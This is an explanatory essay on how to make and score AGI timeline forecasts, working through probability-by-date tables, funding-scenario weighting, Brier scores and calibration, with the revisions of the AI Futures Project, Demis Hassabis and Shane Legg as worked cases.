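A forecast can fail because the technology was harder than the forecaster thought, or because someone cut the budget or changed the policy. Readers can tell which only if the forecaster wrote down at the start how hard they expected the technology to be and what funding and policy they expected. A forecast that people can use and score therefore includes an exact target, a probability for each of several dates, the evidence for those probabilities, the funding and policy assumed, and the developments that would lead the forecaster to revise it.

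Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but wishes it had been more precise and had included intermediate steps. Predictions about earlier steps would have let outsiders check Anthropic's progress while there was still time to act on what they found. Using its own, more specific definition, Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent.

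Giving a probability for each date matters because the chances are usually lopsided. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published these dates for the Automated Coder, their milestone for fully automating coding.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
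| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Halstead's and Lifland's medians differ by only a year, but their 90 percent dates differ by more than twenty, so someone planning for a long wait would learn almost nothing from the medians.

Even a median is easy to confuse with other numbers. *AI 2027* describes the year its authors thought most likely for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028. When the project released a new model in December 2025, several newspapers compared that most likely year with the default result on the model's website, which was a different kind of number and used Lifland's assumptions instead of Kokotajlo's. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects the comparison and reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026.

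When forecasters write down the evidence behind a date, other people can later find where it went wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast when AGI would arrive by estimating how much computing power it would need, partly from comparisons with the brain, and how fast the available computing power was growing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the structure of her argument has held up very well, but its date in the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late. In 2023 Tom Davidson added a term for AI improving itself, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox could grade Davidson's model against real data, which nobody can do for a date based on a general sense of the field.

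### Weighting the budgets

A forecaster who doesn't know what the budget will be can give a chance for each possible budget and combine them:

*chance by a date = sum over all funding scenarios of (chance of the scenario × chance by that date in the scenario)*

The scenarios must not overlap, and their chances must add up to 100 percent. As an invented example, suppose there is a 70 percent chance of sustained funding, which would give a 60 percent chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030. There is a 30 percent chance of reduced funding, which would give a 25 percent chance. Then

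*0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 25% = 42% + 7.5% = 49.5%*

The same forecaster can do this for other dates. All the numbers in this table are invented too.

| By the end of | Sustained funding | Reduced funding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 35% | 15% | 29% |
| 2030 | 60% | 25% | 49.5% |
| 2035 | 80% | 45% | 69.5% |
| 2040 | 88% | 60% | 79.6% |

If investors then cut their funding, the chance of human-level AI by 2030 falls from 49.5 to 25 percent, and the median date moves from early 2031 to 2037, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about the technology. A newspaper that printed only the two medians would make it look as though the forecaster had become less optimistic about AI itself.

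The reason for a cut can change the forecast, though. Investors might cut funding because of a recession or because AI has stopped improving, and the 25 percent covers both cases. If the two are equally likely, it could be the average of 35 percent for a recession and 15 percent for stalled progress. Once the forecaster learns the reason, they replace the 25 percent with the figure for that case.

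The scenarios should be defined as exactly as the target, such as by a level of spending for each year. Estimates of how computing power affects progress, like those in the compute-slowdown model, can help forecasters estimate the chance of reaching the target in each scenario.

A forecast also depends on what it assumes about policy. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of its forecasters had explicitly left that possibility out. Lifland and colleagues then decided that all their forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's even odds by November 2027, but sees a 20 percent chance of a slowdown that would cut those odds to 10 percent, should therefore give an overall probability of 42 percent (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10).

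Keeping the parts separate also lets the forecaster score each one. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent earns 0.25. Suppose that funding falls and human-level AI doesn't arrive by 2030. The forecaster in the example gets (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 for the budget, which is poor, and (0.25 − 0)² = 0.06 for the technology, which is good. The combined forecast of 49.5 percent would have scored about 0.25, without showing that one part was poor and the other good. The 60 percent forecast gets no score, because it applied only if funding didn't fall.

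### Revisions at the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually full record of how its forecasts have changed. The table gives the two men's medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They said their dates had last moved by a year and a half, and the last row subtracts that amount.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
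|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Their forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart in April 2025. One would hope to see forecasts converge as evidence accumulates, but they may also converge because people work together. Lifland thinks he changed his forecast in mid-2024 partly because he was spending time around people who expected AGI soon. He has forgotten exactly why he made that change and the one before it, so he can no longer check whether the reasons were good.

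In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons for the changes. METR had updated its measurements of time horizons, and three new models had continued the fast recent trend. Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon doubled every four months instead of every five and a half. He had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80 percent success rate, from three years to one.

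That last change, a judgement about the target, divided the requirement by three. This removes the need for about 1.6 doublings, which take six months at the new pace and almost nine at the old one. If the trend is steady, the change accounts for a third to a half of the year and a half by which his date moved.

By August the forecasters wanted to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knows which one corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added a method based on AI companies' revenue and another, their favourite, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If *s* is the speed-up, so that *s* = 2 means working twice as fast, the simple version assumes that *s* − 1 keeps doubling at regular intervals:

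*months left = doubling time × log₂((s needed − 1) ÷ (s now − 1))*

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. These estimates give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. Changing only the estimate of the current speed-up gives very different dates.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
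|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (low result in METR's repeated trial) | 5 months | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 (high result in the same trial) | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |

So the date depends heavily on a speed-up that programmers are bad at judging for themselves. In the full model, the doublings come faster as AI does more of the work, which helped bring Kokotajlo's median forward to November 2027.

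He was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. The agreement made him slightly more confident. It is fairly weak evidence, though, because one person chose all the inputs and the methods share much of the same model. The forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views.

Three months later they moved their dates again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

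They now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody substantially slows AI down on purpose. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. Three weeks after the new forecast, Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run, but this hardly counts as a substantial slowdown if the time lost is only the two or three days that Lifland estimates.

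One of their methods shows how new evidence can change a forecast. They ran the model many times with different inputs and kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in these futures is February 2027. The date is later if the speed-up must also have been 1.2-fold in May, because futures that meet both conditions have slower growth than most of the others. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

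This method's weakness is that it relies on futures the forecasters had thought very unlikely. If the model is wrong in some deeper way, those futures may match the evidence by accident. The forecasters looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. METR's estimate is also very uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If the pace were 1.3 times, AI itself would contribute a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, no more than the forecasters assume for May.

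It was also the second time in a year that the forecasters had changed their dates because of this quantity. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because the forecasters had come to expect AI to help less with research before that point. METR's report suggests that this change was a mistake, and they could find the assumption behind it because they had written it down.

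### Successive dates from Hassabis and Legg

Hassabis has explained his dates in much less detail, so it is harder to say how far he has moved.

| When | What he said about AGI | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | perhaps 50% within five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| December 2025 | five to ten years | end of 2030 to end of 2035 |
| January 2026 | five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | "very good chance" within five years | by spring 2031 |
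| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

The first entry comes from Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*, a Turkish newspaper's account of an interview, and is the only one that gives a numerical probability. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports the December and October statements. From December to October, the near end of Hassabis's range moved about two years earlier and the far end about six. But the Wall Street Journal profile in which he gave the October range describes his previous one as three to five years, which would make the revision much smaller. The Free Press Journal calls the exact sequence disputed.

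The forecast's target may have changed too, since the January definition that Marcus quotes included physical skill and the October one didn't. Accounts of the October profile also disagree about the physics test. In the Free Press Journal's version, an AI with the knowledge of 1911 has to find general relativity. In Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), an AI with the knowledge of 1901 has to make Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2029 will need to know which test Hassabis meant.

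His reasons are also hard to connect to the new date. In January, he was quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) as thinking that AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. He named much the same gaps in April, in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. Tom's Guide attributes his growing confidence partly to AI agents, but still lists continual learning and memory among the unsolved problems. If none of these gaps has closed, he must expect them to close faster than he did in January. Others could judge whether he was right to if he listed what he had seen.

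Shane Legg has changed his date far less. Hassabis recalls Legg predicting in 2010 that AGI would take twenty years. In ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), Legg stands by his earlier forecast of a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. He repeated the figure in December 2025 for "minimal AGI", the lower of his two thresholds, and was still comfortable with it in September 2026, according to CNA. On 25 November he provisionally put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

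An increase from 50 to 65 percent sounds small, but the deadline had come closer in the meantime. Suppose that in December 2025 Legg had spread his 50 percent evenly over the 24 months of 2026 and 2027. By the end of November 2026, eleven of those months had passed without minimal AGI, using up 23 percentage points. The chance for the remaining months would be

*27 ÷ (100 − 23) ≈ 35%*

So Legg needed good news just to stay at 50 percent, and a lot of it to reach 65. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the strength of the evidence, so going from 35 to 65 percent means the year's news was about 3.4 times as likely if minimal AGI arrives before 2028 as if it doesn't. If his earlier "by 2028" included 2028 itself, the revision was larger still.

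### Learning, or a range that was too narrow

Good forecasters change their probabilities when they learn something, but large changes should be rare. Suppose someone gives an event a chance *p*, and there is a chance *x* that they will later raise it to *q*. If their probabilities are sound, the event happens in a fraction *q* of the cases where they raise it, so *x* × *q* can't be more than *p*. Therefore

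*chance of ever going from p to q ≤ p ÷ q*

A well-calibrated forecast of 50 percent can later rise to 65 percent up to 77 percent of the time, so Legg's revision is no reason to doubt his earlier forecast.

For Hassabis, the answer depends on what "five to ten years" meant. If he was 80 percent sure of that range in December 2025, with 10 percent on either side, he gave AGI at most a 10 percent chance of arriving before the end of 2030. By October he seems to have thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of arriving by late 2029. A sound forecaster would go from 10 percent to 50 percent or more at most 20 percent of the time, so the old range was probably too narrow. But if he meant that AGI had even odds of arriving by some year between 2030 and 2035, he may already have given it a 30 percent chance of arriving before 2030. A sound forecaster could then make the revision up to 60 percent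 of the time, and it could easily be ordinary learning.

The direction of changes is another clue. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* collects repeated forecasts by the same people. In 2025 only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier, while everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The post adds that people who follow Bayes' rule shouldn't be able to predict which way they will move. Strictly, only the expected change has to be zero. The forecaster in the funding example has a 70 percent chance of going up by 10.5 points and a 30 percent chance of going down by 24.5, which average out to zero even though an increase is more likely.

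Kokotajlo's recorded AGI forecasts moved to earlier dates four times between 2018 and 2022, to later dates four times up to January 2026, and then to earlier dates three times. If a coin toss decided each direction, eleven changes would include two or fewer reversals only about 5 percent of the time. The changes weren't coin tosses, and some of the early dates are reconstructions, but the pattern is what one would expect from someone who reacts too little to each piece of news and has to catch up later.

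Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that many people did this in November 2026. He asks why they needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. He also worries that some are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

The AI Futures Project's surprise over the speed-up is harder to classify. An event with a 4 percent chance happens once in 25 times, and the project forecasts many quantities. But Todd scored forecasts over the same period and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred, which makes it more likely that the project's ranges left too little room for fast progress.

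Lifland instead corrected the model's forecasts toward later dates. In April 2025 the project's model put a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he said 2030 to allow for factors the model had left out. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, and he again moved his dates later than the model's. By November he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder to build than a coder, in 2027. Unknown factors are a good reason to widen a range in both directions. They justify moving the whole range later only if the forecaster has reason to think most of them will cause delays, as forgotten steps do in a builder's plan.
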